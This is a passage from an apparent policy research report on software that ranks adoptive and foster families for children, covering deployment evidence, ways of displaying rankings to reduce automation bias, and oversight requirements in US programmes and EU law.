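The evidence from Pennsylvania mostly describes the problem its redesigned tool was supposed to fix. In the spring of 2011, Slaugh and colleagues, together with a state manager, surveyed the caseworkers of every child then active with the adoption exchange. About 65% said they never or rarely first found the families with whom they successfully placed children through the exchange.

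Most of them didn't endorse the exchange's recommendations, but more than 60% agreed that the data on families were helpful for screening and that the data on children were accurate. They therefore mainly distrusted the recommendations, which is reasonable given the faulty code behind them.

They also reported problems within their own profession. About 65% knew of caseworkers whose personal preferences gave them a negative view of certain families, and 53% knew of some who struggled to decide on a placement because they were emotionally attached to the child. An agency that stops using a poor ranking goes back to relying on caseworkers' judgement, with these same problems.

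Of the 1,514 children with known outcomes who registered with the exchange between 2005 and 2013, 41.4% were adopted, 19.1% had another good outcome such as a permanent guardian, and 12.4% reached adulthood in care. In Slaugh and colleagues' linear model, 28 factors from the children's registration explained about a third of the variation in these outcomes, and age mattered most. A habit of using bad language lowered the expected outcome by 0.118 on the managers' 0-to-1 scale, slightly more than a diagnosis of intellectual disability did (0.109). This surprised the managers, who began to mention bad language in training as a possible obstacle to placement.

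This analysis is a baseline for the tool, because the exchange's recommendations were faulty or switched off during part of the period it covers. The paper does not compare real adoptions before and after the redesign. The improvement it reports comes from the simulation, which assumes that caseworkers offer the child to families in the recommended order, up to ten times. Caseworkers who rarely used the exchange to find families in 2011 might not do that.

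### Why the results differ so much

| Deployment | Use | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Florida agency | Required for every child | Final adoptions | Similar children statewide | 44.9% more within three years |
| Other Florida agencies | Optional | Matches made on the platform | None | 2% to 10% of children needing a search |
| Georgia and Virginia | Limited trials | Final adoptions | None | One or two a year |
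| ECAP in Kansas | Some placements | Moves and time to a permanent home | Children placed without it | 22% fewer moves, 53 days sooner |
| Pennsylvania, 2011 | Registration required, advice optional | Caseworkers' opinions | None | 65% said rarely or never the first source |

Required use probably matters because a matching platform needs both caseworkers and families. Outside the one committed agency, families in Florida didn't have to register with the platform. A caseworker who tried it would have found few local families and had little reason to return. Families who registered and heard nothing would have had little reason to keep their profiles up to date. The committed agency avoided this cycle by putting all its children on the platform and requiring its caseworkers to search there.

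Agencies may also have had a financial or political reason to limit their use of Family-Match. Florida keeps a "credit" balance for each agency's adoptions, and Adoption-Share told the National Governors Association that this balance was affected when a family from another agency's area adopted a child. Such adoptions made up 47% of those through Family-Match. The state changed the formula in 2020, shortly before the committed agency's results pulled ahead of the other agencies' results, but that agency was already using the platform for everyone.

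The same 47% suggests that much of the benefit comes from a larger pool of families. In the Pennsylvania simulation, merging 20 separate regions into one statewide pool raised the adoption rate by 3.4 to 10.7 percentage points, about as much as the best ranking method added. Software that puts every approved family in one database can therefore help a lot even if its ranking is poor, because caseworkers see families they had never heard of.

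The pool also has to contain families who are ready to adopt. The Florida platform sent postcards to families the agencies had already approved. Georgia's pilot included families who joined before their home study, and some of them could have scored highly with a child while still months from approval or unsure that they wanted to adopt. This may be one reason some families were unwilling to adopt, though social workers in Florida also complained of unwilling families.

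The same record can look like a success or a disappointment, depending on the measure. Family-Match's *Child Placement Agency Case Study* reports over 225 matches in two and a half years, and over 80 final adoptions, at FamiliesFirst Network, a Florida agency. Some of the other matches were probably still on their way to adoption, and some had presumably failed. In Georgia and Virginia, the Associated Press counted only adoptions, a stricter measure that takes longer to show results. None of these counts shows how many of the adoptions lasted.

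### Ignored more often than obeyed

There is much more evidence of caseworkers distrusting or not using the software in these deployments than of them deferring to it. Most Florida agencies barely used their tool even though it was free, Virginia's social workers complained about theirs, and Pennsylvania's caseworkers found families for children by other means. An agency that worries only about caseworkers following the rankings too closely may be preparing for the less common problem, at least while use is voluntary.

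This changes when use is required, because caseworkers can't ignore a list they have to search. The best evidence on their attitudes is a 2023 survey of the Florida platform's 73 active users, of whom 51 replied. Dierks and colleagues report that about 64% were satisfied and 14% dissatisfied. The survey left out people who had stopped using the platform, so it would have missed many of its critics. Satisfaction ratings also don't measure whether caseworkers check the ranking or just accept it.

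None of these studies isolates the effect of rank order. The Florida logs record when a caseworker first opened the list of families, but the agency didn't track which families she then viewed. Caseworkers could also view the families on a map, which didn't show them in ranked order. Without records of profile views, nobody can calculate how often caseworkers opened the first profile compared with the tenth, or whether they chose high-ranked families more often than the families' merits warranted.

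A testimonial in the FamiliesFirst Network case study comes closest to describing someone reading the list. A worker had to find an adoptive home quickly for a little girl about whom she had "very little information". She started with the highest-scoring families and found one with a photograph of everyone in Disney costumes. She remembered that the girl loved dressing up, was impressed by the family's compatibility score of 98%, and contacted them. The family said yes. Their position on the list, their score and the costumes could each have led her to choose them, so even she might not know which was decisive.

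## Changing how recommendations are shown

An agency can change what its caseworkers see without changing the scores. It can hide the scores until a caseworker has made a first choice, remove the ranking, show how uncertain each score is, or add families that the software ranked low. Most experiments on such changes used volunteers and tasks with a known right answer, so they are indirect evidence about how the changes would affect adoption casework.

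The family search for the nine-year-old boy who uses a wheelchair can show what each change would do. This version adds families D and E to families A, B and C. The scores again come from the Pennsylvania formula with its original weights.

| Place | Family | Age 9 | Physical disability | Behaviour at school | Asthma | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | in range | approved | will consider | will consider | 97.4% |
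| 2 | D | in range | approved | will consider | unacceptable | 97.2% |
| 3 | A | in range | approved | unacceptable | acceptable | 95.3% |
| 4 | E | in range | will consider | acceptable | acceptable | 76.3% |
| 5 | C | range ends at 8 | approved | acceptable | acceptable | 52.6% |

Family C's age range is still the outdated one, so a single telephone call would raise its score to 100%.

### A first choice before the scores appear

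In this design, the caseworker gets the five files in random order, without scores. She records which family she prefers, then sees the ranked list and can change her mind. The scores can't influence her first reading of the files, and she will have opened the file for family C, whose only obstacle is the age range.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two related ones on 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others could see the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to ask for it. Researchers call these requirements **cognitive forcing functions** because they interrupt quick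 judgements and push people to think.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

With the obstacles, people regained a little under half of the accuracy they lost to wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that participants also relied on the AI less when it was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that participants answered about 72% of those correctly without an obstacle and 67% with one.

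The researchers found no significant difference between the three obstacles, so the experiment doesn't show that having people choose first works better than making them wait briefly. Participants rated the obstacles as more complex to use, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can reduce performance.

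Professionals seem to keep their initial answers after seeing a recommendation. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 initial answers, roughly one change for every 20 disagreements with the AI.

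On the findings with the most reliable answers, radiologists who judged first were right more often than the others when the AI was wrong (66% vs. 62%), but slightly less often when it was right (94% vs. 96%). Taken at face value, these differences mean that judging first improves overall accuracy only if more than a third of the AI's advice is wrong. That threshold is very rough because there were so few radiologists.

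The extra step did not measurably slow the radiologists. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. It would probably slow a caseworker more, because she would have to read five home studies before seeing any scores.

The caseworker should also record how sure she is of her initial choice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 answers in which people had initially disagreed with an AI. They switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. If a caseworker writes "family E, almost certain" and then proposes family B, that is much stronger evidence of deference than if she had been unsure from the start.

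### A shortlist without ranks

The software could instead show a few families in random order, without scores. One family would still be listed first, but shuffling the list for each search would stop the same families from getting that advantage every time.

A shortlist's length can vary with the software's confidence. A **prediction set** is a list built to contain the right answer at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time, so it gets longer when the software is less confident. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared such sets with lists that always had three options. The 450 participants identified objects, emotions in online comments, or types of names. A third of them got no help.

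The sets and the fixed lists contained the right answer about equally often, but people did better with the sets on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with a fixed list of three options. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. On two of the tasks, the model's first choice was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

Neither kind of list showed the model's order or scores, so this trial supports varying the length of a shortlist but doesn't test whether removing the ranks helps.

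An agency could build a set of families for the boy using 99 past searches. For each search, it would calculate the gap between the highest score on the list and the score of the family it chose. It would then take the 90th smallest gap. If that gap were 25 percentage points, the software would show every family within 25 points of the highest score, in this case B, D, A and E, in random order.

If future searches resemble past ones, at least 90% of the time such a set will contain the family the agency would have chosen. That family may not be the best one, since nobody knows which families would have been best in the 99 searches. If caseworkers used to pick from the top because of the ranking, the gaps will be small and the shortlist will keep them picking from the top. The 90% is also an average across children, so it could be 95% for eight children in nine and 50% for the ninth, who might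 have unusual needs.

Family C is missing from the set, so it matters whether the caseworker may consider families outside it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) report an experiment with 2,751 people, who did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose outside it. But a compulsory set can block someone who would have found the right answer alone. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) describe this kind of harm and report a trade-off between it and accuracy. An agency that can't check how often its sets leave out the best family has little reason to make them compulsory.

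Removing the order also discards whatever the software got right. In the earlier illustration with five families, a one-by-one search was worth 7.62 to the child when the best family was listed first and 5.74 when it was listed fifth. A random order is worth 6.39 on average. If the software listed the best family first in some searches and last in all the others, shuffling would be better only if the software listed it first in less than about 35% of searches. This assumes that the caseworker calls families in the order listed. Shuffling does less harm if she reads every file before calling anyone.

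### Ranges, reasons and missing data

A ranked list can keep its scores and show how little separates them, for example by calculating the lowest and highest score each family could have. Here, "will consider" could mean anything from refusal to full acceptance, and family C's age range, which is old, could be right or wrong.

| Family | Score | Possible range | Note beside the score |
|---|---|---|---|
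| B | 97.4% | 94.8–100% | Undecided about behaviour and asthma |
| D | 97.2% | 94.8–99.5% | Undecided about behaviour, refuses asthma |
| A | 95.3% | 95.3% | Refuses serious behaviour problems |
| E | 76.3% | 52.6–100% | Undecided about physical disability |
| C | 52.6% | 52.6–100% | Age range is three years old |

All five ranges include 95.3%, so the recorded answers don't establish that any family fits better than another. The caseworker needs the note as well as the range, because the range alone would mislead her about family A, whose score looks the most certain only because its refusal is firm.

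The veterinary study suggests why sharp labels are risky. The AI flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, the share of findings marked as present jumped from 20% just below that line to 48% just above it. Among those who made their own judgment before seeing the flags, it rose from 25% to 40%. The label "first place" may give family B a similar advantage over family D, although the two families differ only in their answers about asthma.

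Evidence that people use stated uncertainty well is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and found no significant improvement over showing the explanation alone.

Software can also withhold predictions that are uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Withholding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed more of the cases that needed attention. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which an adoption agency couldn't do. Caseworkers might also overlook a family without a score.

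*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) tests CoMatch, a system that makes the matches it is most confident in and leaves the rest to a person. In a study where 800 people assigned fictional patients to appointments, the combination did better than either people or software alone. However, the researchers had given the participants more accurate information than the software. Copying this design directly for adoption would let software place some children without a caseworker's decision.

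Showing reasons beside a score can make people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which explanations had this effect on advice, apparently because people took an explanation as a sign of competence and didn't examine what it said. In their own experiment, people who saw a wrong suggestion with an explanation did far worse than people with no AI. Every suggestion came with an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the suggestion.

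*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar problem among tutors and members of the public. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more wrong decisions than people who saw none, whether the suggestion was a label alone or came with written reasons or highlighted text. With the label alone, tutors decided wrongly 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%, so expertise helped only a little.

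These results are a reason to avoid notes that promote the top family, such as "excellent match on age and disability". The notes in the table instead give the caseworker something to check, and she would know exactly what to ask from the one beside family C. That is a reasonable argument for using them, but the experiments didn't test notes of this kind. Also, unless the formula is public, a caseworker can't tell whether a stated reason really produced the score.

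### Adding families from further down

A list could also include a family whose score would normally exclude it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild version of this with 1,600 people who played a wildfire-fighting game. An AI scored every possible move, and players could choose only moves that scored close to the best. A small random boost sometimes let in a lower-ranked move. People using the system did about 30% better than people playing without it and over 2% better than the AI alone.

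That boost wouldn't help family C. The system first rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, which puts family A at 0.95, family E at 0.53 and family C at 0. If it accepts anything within 0.1 of the best and draws boosts with a typical size of 0.1, it would show B, D and A, add E about once in 5,000 lists, and practically never add C. The researchers used the boost to help the system find the best list length, and it does little for an option whose score is badly wrong.

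Adding one family drawn at random from those left off the shortlist would work better. The caseworker would see B, D and A, plus either E or C with equal probability. If the full list had 50 families, family C's chance would be only about 2%. The agency could raise that chance by drawing only from families whose highest possible score would put them on the shortlist. Random additions would also produce results for kinds of families that caseworkers would otherwise never investigate.

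Replacing a top-ranked family with a randomly chosen one can lower the chance of finding a match, by an amount that depends on how good the ranking is. Suppose a caseworker has time to investigate three families, and half of the top-ranked families are suitable, compared with one in five of the others. Investigating three top-ranked families finds at least one match 87.5% of the time. Replacing one of them with a random family from the others lowers this to 80%. If the ranking is no better than chance, the replacement makes no difference.

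The caseworker may ignore the extra family if the screen labels it as random. The agency could instead tell staff that some families are chosen at random without saying which ones, much as the Swiss refugee trial mixed random recommendations with the software's.

### Combining two rankings

*Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care* (Highsmith, 2024) proposes a rule that uses the caseworker's ranking of homes as well as the algorithm's. The rule avoids placing a child in a home if the caseworker and the algorithm both rank another home higher.

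Suppose the boy's caseworker reads the files and ranks the families E, B, C, D, A, while the software ranks them B, D, A, E, C. Both rankings put B above D and A, and both put E above C, so the rule leaves B and E. The caseworker would see those two families with both rankings beside them. Family C would have stayed on the list only if she had ranked it first, because the software puts every other family above it. In general, a family with a low score stays on the list only if the caseworker ranks it above every family that the software ranks higher.

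The guarantee has limits when an agency places many children at once. If two children need the same home, one has to go elsewhere, even if everyone agrees that the home would have been better. Highsmith also proves that no rule of this kind is strategy-proof, so a caseworker can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. His mechanisms can be "non-obviously manipulable", which roughly means that a false ranking improves neither the best nor the worst result she could face, so she would need detailed knowledge of the other rankings to benefit from one.

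In simulations from an early 2025 draft, the approach increased the share of lasting placements by 7.8 to 8.6 percentage points, from 48.6%. When the simulations included errors in the algorithm's predictions, the gain was 6.5 to 7.0 points. The draft gives different figures in its introduction and conclusion. It also simulated caseworkers' preferences, while an August 2025 revision adds an experiment that collected real ones. Highsmith concludes that current practice misses important gains from matching particular children with particular homes. These gains are still predictions from a model of how placements would turn out.

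### What researchers have tried with caseworkers

No trial appears to have tested shuffled shortlists, score ranges or randomly added families with adoption caseworkers. Highsmith's experiment with caseworkers comes closest, but it collected their preferences to feed a matching rule and didn't compare ways of showing a list. Grimon and Mills randomised whether child protection teams could see a risk score at all. The teams in Douglas County discussed each report before looking at the score, but no comparison group saw the score first. Pennsylvania and Tennessee already show how a family compares with a child on each characteristic, but there is no published evidence of how this affects caseworkers' choices.

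Such a trial needn't be large. An agency could randomly assign each search to the usual ranked list or a new display, and count how often caseworkers call families like C, whose only mismatch is an old answer. If they called 20% of such families under the usual list and 40% under the new display, about 80 searches per display, each including one such family, would usually be enough to detect the difference. For comparison, the Florida agency that moved every search to a platform handled 335 children in less than five years.

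## Who must check a recommendation: agencies, committees and law

The US government is paying for more matching software, and officials promise that people will keep the final decision. How well this protects children depends on which errors reviewers can see. Most reviews start only after someone has noticed a family, so they are better at catching an unsuitable choice than at finding a suitable family that was overlooked.

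### New federal money for matching

On 13 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on foster care, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025). It gives the health secretary 180 days to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI, partly to "improve caregiver and child matching". It also calls for an annual scorecard that covers matching and placement disruptions. The order doesn't mention human review of recommendations, and it gives families no right they could enforce in court.

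The money comes through the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that funds state child welfare programmes. ACF first offered it mainly for predicting risk, such as identifying families who could safely stay out of the system (Administration for Children and Families, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that the winners have broader plans. Some will use the money to sort hotline calls, and others for foster placements, permanency or paperwork.

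ACF chose Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation from 21 applications. Each gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". He also said any state can already claim federal money for half of certain costs, so the software could spread without another round of grants.

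### Indiana's algorithm

Indiana plans to use its grant for a matching algorithm, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). The algorithm is meant to find patterns in successful placements and repeat them, and a new interface would show the matches to staff and foster parents. Harmony Gist, the child services department's chief of staff, said staff would review matches and override any they considered unsuitable.

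The Indiana Department of Child Services' announcement, *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), doesn't mention matching. Its list of aims, which repeats the federal announcement almost word for word, includes "predictive risk models".

An AI version would conflict with Indiana's current rules. The Indiana Department of Child Services' *Use of AI Assisted Work* (2026), in force since 16 March, bars staff from using AI to "replace or support decision making" about placements and from entering confidential information into an AI tool. Gist expects AI to become more accessible to the department during the three years. Indiana would then go from forbidding AI support for placement decisions to allowing it with a right of override, which is a much weaker protection.

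Overriding a recommendation also does little about a shortage of homes. If only one home has a bed, a caseworker who doubts the match has no other home to choose, though software might find a vacancy that staff had overlooked. Focal News reports that 228 Indiana children stayed in a department office for more than 23 hours in 2025, and that the number of foster homes has been falling faster than the number of children in care.

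### The adoption-matching hubs

The largest project focuses on adoption. In July 2026, ACF invited applications for regional hubs that would build matching tools and test them with public child welfare agencies. The summary page, Administration for Children and Families' *Technology Enhanced Adoptive Family Recruiting and Matching* (2026), lists four awards and $10.7 million, but the full announcement, Administration for Children and Families' *Technology-Enhanced Adoption Recruitment and Matching Innovation Hubs* (2026), lists three hubs and $10 million, with a planned start on 30 September. The maximum awards in the full announcement would total about $58 million over five years, if Congress provides the money.

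The announcement requires human oversight of every decision-support tool, a clear process for handling errors, and transparency about how the tools produce their results. Applicants have to explain how the technology will support professional judgement without replacing it. But it doesn't define oversight, so a hub could apparently meet the requirement by giving a caseworker an override button, even if the caseworker has no time to read a second file.

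The suggested performance measures include how often staff use the tools, how satisfied they are, how long adoptions take and how many placements break down. They leave out how often staff reject a recommendation, although hubs may add their own measures. Another suggested measure is the number of potential families identified per child. Software that listed 50 families for every child would score very well on this measure, even if caseworkers opened only two of the files.

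Hubs must record a baseline and set yearly targets, but the announcement doesn't require a comparison group. In Florida, a before-and-after comparison would have missed most of the possible benefit, because the committed agency's circuit increased its lead over the state average mainly because that average fell. In a good period for adoptions, the same method could just as easily have made a general improvement look like an effect of the software.

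The announcement does not require testing for racial or other bias. ACF says it will provide guidance on civil rights, but it bars hubs, as far as the law permits, from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. A hub that wanted to check whether its ranking disadvantaged Black children would first have to work out whether the ban covered the check. The same terms prohibit activities that show preference based on race, which could rule out scoring families' racial preferences, as Pennsylvania does.

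### What each check can catch

Two of Florida's existing rules could catch ranking errors. One requires a team to identify and rate possible families every 45 days. The other sends a case to a five-person committee when the agency turns down an interested family for another. Both rules apply whether or not the agency uses software.

| Check | What starts it | Poor family ranked first | Good family ranked twentieth | Good family removed by a filter |
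|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's override | She opens the family's file | Can catch it | Only if she reads that far | Can't catch it |
| Florida rating team | The team identifies the family | Can catch it | Only if the team looks that far | Only if a member already knows the family |
| Selection committee | Someone puts the family forward | Can catch it | Usually can't | Usually can't |
| Five-person review | The agency turns down an interested family | Only if another family was turned down | Only if the family applied | Only if the family applied |

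The rating team is the more promising of the two Florida checks because it makes a second judgement on a written scale. If its members rate families before they see the match scores, every large disagreement between rating and score is worth examining. If they see the scores first, their ratings may just repeat the scores.

Repeated meetings also let the team consider lower-ranked families, but slowly. If the team takes three new families from the ranked list at each meeting, it reaches the tenth to twelfth families at the fourth meeting, 135 days after the first. If the child has moved in with someone else by then, the team never considers those families, even if one of them would have been a much better choice.

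The five-person review works best when an agency announces a child to everyone. If 40 families respond and the agency chooses one, the committee could have up to 39 refusals to review. These could include the refusal of a family that the software ranked last or removed because of an old address, since that family heard about the child from the announcement.

With a ranked list, the caseworker may call one family, find it suitable and stop. The agency has followed the rule, but the 39 other families who might have applied were never refused, so they have nothing to appeal. Ranking spares families and staff many fruitless applications, but it also removes the refusals that used to trigger a review.

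An agency that moves to ranked lists would need a new trigger for review. It could, for example, require a second person to look at a few unopened files before any placement goes to committee. In the case of the nine-year-old boy, that person would only have to notice that family C's age range had last been updated three years earlier and phone the family.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

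Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can make things worse. It finds that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they tend to miss an algorithm's mistakes and often override it when it is right. It also finds that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt faulty or controversial tools, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors.

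Green also objects that oversight moves responsibility from the agencies and companies that choose and build the software to the front-line workers who use it. If an adoption placement fails, a caseworker who chose the top-ranked family could be blamed for not overriding the software, and one who chose another family could be blamed for ignoring it. In either case, the managers who bought an untested ranking could point to the caseworker's right to override it.

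Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. He then wants the public or its representatives to be able to review and reject the plan. His argument doesn't call for removing workers from decisions. Doing so would lose what they know, and they often know things the software doesn't, as Allegheny's staff did when the screen showed wrong scores.

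Both sides are partly right about family matching. The reply to Green's criticism is convincing for families whose files the caseworker opens, but the criticism is hard to answer for families she never sees, because she can't apply her knowledge and good judgement to them. A promise that staff can override matches, like Indiana's, doesn't help a family that isn't among them.

Requiring evidence for software but not for an agency's existing search can hold the software to too high a standard. Caseworkers in Pennsylvania reported that some colleagues disliked certain families for personal reasons, and no committee audits which families a caseworker remembers. A fair test would compare the ranked list and its proposed checks with the existing search. Agencies could run a small test before buying the software by including a few families with known errors in their records and counting how many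 of those errors staff find.

### European rules on oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much, particularly when the system gives recommendations.

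This is more specific than the American requirement, but awareness alone may not be enough. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were influenced by them. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure whether the people overseeing a system correct its mistakes.

It is also doubtful that the article covers family matching. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and none of them mentions matching children with families. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A match score does neither in the ordinary sense, because the child is already in care and the family has already passed its home study.

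A lawyer would have to stretch the wording to argue that a suitable family is itself an essential service, and that software affects access to it when it keeps a child from being considered for one. The wording fits some related tools much better, such as an assessment that sets a child's level of care or a program that calculates foster payments. A product that combined such an assessment with a ranking of homes could be high-risk because of the assessment.

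If the list did apply, a developer would have trouble avoiding it by calling the ranking preparatory. The Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare for a human decision, but never those that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate their characteristics or behaviour. Scoring a couple on their personalities and marriage is almost certainly profiling.

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

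### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law may also apply to matching software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. An agency might think Article 22 can't apply to its ranked list because a caseworker always makes the choice.

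The EU Court of Justice weakened that defence in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and it explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

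The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

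Secret match scores create the same gap. An agency can't explain a formula it has never seen, and the developer can say that caseworkers make the decisions. By analogy with SCHUFA, a European family could argue that the score was the decision if caseworkers relied on it heavily enough. But that ruling concerned contracts, and not being matched with one child may not count as a significant effect. A family that a filter had hidden from every caseworker for three years would have a stronger case, and so would a child whose placement followed from the score.

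Under the SCHUFA ruling, how people use a rating matters as well as their formal authority over the decision. The Austrian court that cleared the jobseeker system relied on advisers' power to override it, but under SCHUFA that power might not be enough if advisers nearly always followed the rating.

Heavy reliance on the software is hard to measure because caseworkers who often agree with its recommendations may be deferring to them or reaching the same conclusions independently. To tell a court or its own managers which happened, an agency needs records of what caseworkers did between seeing the ranked list and choosing a family.

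### What an agency would have to log

| Record | What to include | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| List shown | Order, scores, software version, filters, and the families the filters removed | Whether an error in the data hid a family |
| Changes to answers | Old answer, new answer, date and who changed it | Whether staff altered the inputs to get a result |
| First choice | The caseworker's preference before she saw any scores, and how sure she was | Whether the recommendation changed her mind |
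| Files opened | Order, time and position on the list | Which families she never considered |
| Contacts | Dates, replies, and who ended the process | Whether she rejected a family or it refused |
| Reasons | Why she chose this family and passed over those above it | Whether she relied on new facts or on the score |
| Outcomes | Moves, disruptions and adoptions, including later ones | Whether higher-ranked families did better |

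An agency needs the record of contacts to calculate its override rate correctly. Suppose caseworkers choose the top-ranked family in 60 of 100 searches, and in 25 of the other 40, that family had refused or already taken another child. Caseworkers then passed over an available top-ranked family in 15 of 75 searches, or 20%. Without the record, the agency would count all 40 searches as overrides and get a rate of 40%.

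The 60 agreements need the same scrutiny. Suppose that in 18 of them the caseworker had written down a different family before she saw the scores. In six of those 18, she later recorded a fact that explains the change, such as an interview in which the first family said they were moving abroad. In the other 12, the only reason on file is the score. Those 12 are the most likely cases of deference, and a supervisor could discuss them with the caseworkers while they still remember the families, because some of the changes will have had good reasons that nobody wrote down.

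If the log shows that a caseworker opened only one file and proposed that family, the problem is that the caseworker stopped looking too early, which calls for more time or a shorter list. If the caseworker had instead deferred to the score, that would call for a closer look at how staff understand it.

Agencies should require caseworkers to give a reason for their choice of family, whether or not they follow the ranking. If a caseworker has to write a paragraph to depart from the ranking but nothing to follow it, the extra work will push her towards the top family when she is busy. Requiring one sentence in either case would remove that difference. It would also produce better evidence, because her reasons for agreeing with the ranking show whether she used her own judgement or deferred to the software.

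Reviewers can't tell from a log of caseworkers' actions whether an unopened file contained a better family. To find out, someone has to read a random sample of unopened files. If a reviewer reads 60 and finds no family that belonged on the shortlist, the share of unopened files with such a family is probably below 5%. But 5% of a pool of 200 families is ten families for one child. The sample is therefore more useful for finding a common fault, such as out-of-date age ranges, than for proving that the list has missed nobody.

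Logging also has drawbacks. The logs contain sensitive details about children and families, and caseworkers who expect managers to use them for discipline may open files without reading them. An agency could make this less likely by having someone outside the caseworker's chain of command study patterns in the logs, and by naming individuals only when a child may be at risk.

The records also have to last for years. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but an adoption search can take more than a year, and some placements break down years later. According to the Administration for Children and Families, the hubs in the American programme are not allowed to keep an agency's data after their support ends unless they have specific authorisation. An agency that wants to know in 2032 whether it chose the right families in 2027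 will have to keep the log itself.
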